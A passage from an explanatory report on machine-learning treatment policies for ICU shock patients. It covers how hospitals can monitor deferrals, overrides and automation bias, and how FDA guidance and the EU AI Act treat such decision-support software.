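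In practice, nobody knows the effects in the third column. Researchers can instead decide how large an error they will tolerate and use the formula above to calculate the minimum. Where a wrong dose could kill within an hour, they should tolerate less error and defer more often.

### Monitoring deferrals and overrides

After launch, a hospital should record every recommendation and deferral, with the reason for it and the patient's severity before treatment. It should count deferrals separately for each severity group, because a sudden change can reveal a data fault. If the deferral rate for patients with SOFA scores over 15 suddenly falls from 90% to 60%, a failed laboratory feed is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in comparable patients. The software may be treating missing results as normal, which makes very sick patients look less sick.

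Overrides don't reliably show which recommendations are unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulated ward. They would stop about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and 276 of the safe ones, so only 13% of overrides would involve unsafe advice. The other 8 unsafe recommendations would be among the 682 they accepted. Specialists should therefore review a random sample of accepted advice as well as overrides, including extra cases from the most severely ill group. To show with reasonable confidence that fewer than 1% of recommendations in a group are unsafe, they would have to review about 300 from that group and find none unsafe.

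Hospitals would also miss much of the advice's influence if they recorded only whether doctors followed it. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend measuring partial acceptance, since physicians often changed their plans without adopting the recommendation. If doctors enter an intended dose before seeing the advice, at least for a sample of non-urgent decisions, the hospital can measure how much the advice changed the dose. A falling override rate might mean that the advice has improved, or that doctors have stopped checking it.

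The hospital could compare deaths fairly by hiding the advice from doctors for a random share of eligible patients, as long as doctors and patients' representatives have approved this in advance. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors overrode it would repeat the error of the dose-gap plots, because doctors may override the advice mainly when a patient looks worse than the data suggest.

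Retraining also needs care, because once doctors follow the policy, new records will contain more patients who received the treatments it recommends. A system retrained on those records will find more comparable patients and defer less often, even if no one has checked whether the treatments helped.

### What the law requires

In the United States, software can be regulated as a medical device even if doctors are free to reject its advice. A 2016 law excludes decision support software from the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that replaced a 2022 version.

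The software must not analyze medical images or signals, including patterns of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's judgment without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for this review.

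The guidance connects this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and the FDA notes that the bias grows when decisions are urgent. The 2022 version covered time-critical decisions under the criterion about supporting professional judgment. Faruq and Deoras confirmed in a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the FDA still considers urgency, but now under the criterion about independent review. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

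A policy that recommends a vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is falling would almost certainly count as a device, because the decision is urgent and the policy relies on repeated measurements and recommends one specific treatment. The FDA says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate, but only if the software meets the other criteria.

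In the guidance's examples, software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood results to suggest several options for intravenous fluid can fall outside device regulation, but software that analyzes patient data to detect sepsis and raise an alarm is a device. Device status brings a treatment policy under FDA oversight but doesn't prohibit it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A clinician overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

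This duty does not yet apply to such devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Europe's existing rules on medical devices continue to apply in the meantime. Once the new duty applies, a "reject" button alone should not satisfy it for a patient in shock, because the doctor also needs the time and information to use the button.

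### Detection tools are in use, but treatment policies appear not to be

Hospitals already use machine-learning software to detect sepsis. Several US health systems began using the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System in 2023, and HealthDay (2026) reported in May that the FDA had cleared it. Johns Hopkins University, which developed the system, says it has reduced deaths by nearly 20%. That figure concerns finding patients earlier, not choosing their doses. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary examination or antibiotics, whereas a wrong vasopressor dose can cause harm within minutes.

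In *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2022) found 97 studies of machine learning for ICU decision support published up to October 2020. Only 6 of the 97 studies concerned treatment decisions.

No learned policy for choosing ICU treatments appears to be authorized or in routine use, although a hospital could be using one without having published anything about it. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. The 2025 simulation study described such dosing systems as not yet deployed in clinical practice, and in October 2026 Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that these systems face steep barriers to use. The OVISS researchers plan to introduce their vasopressin rule in hospitals, which could change this. If they do, they should not display the rule's advice for patients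 in the most severe shock until a trial has included enough of these patients.
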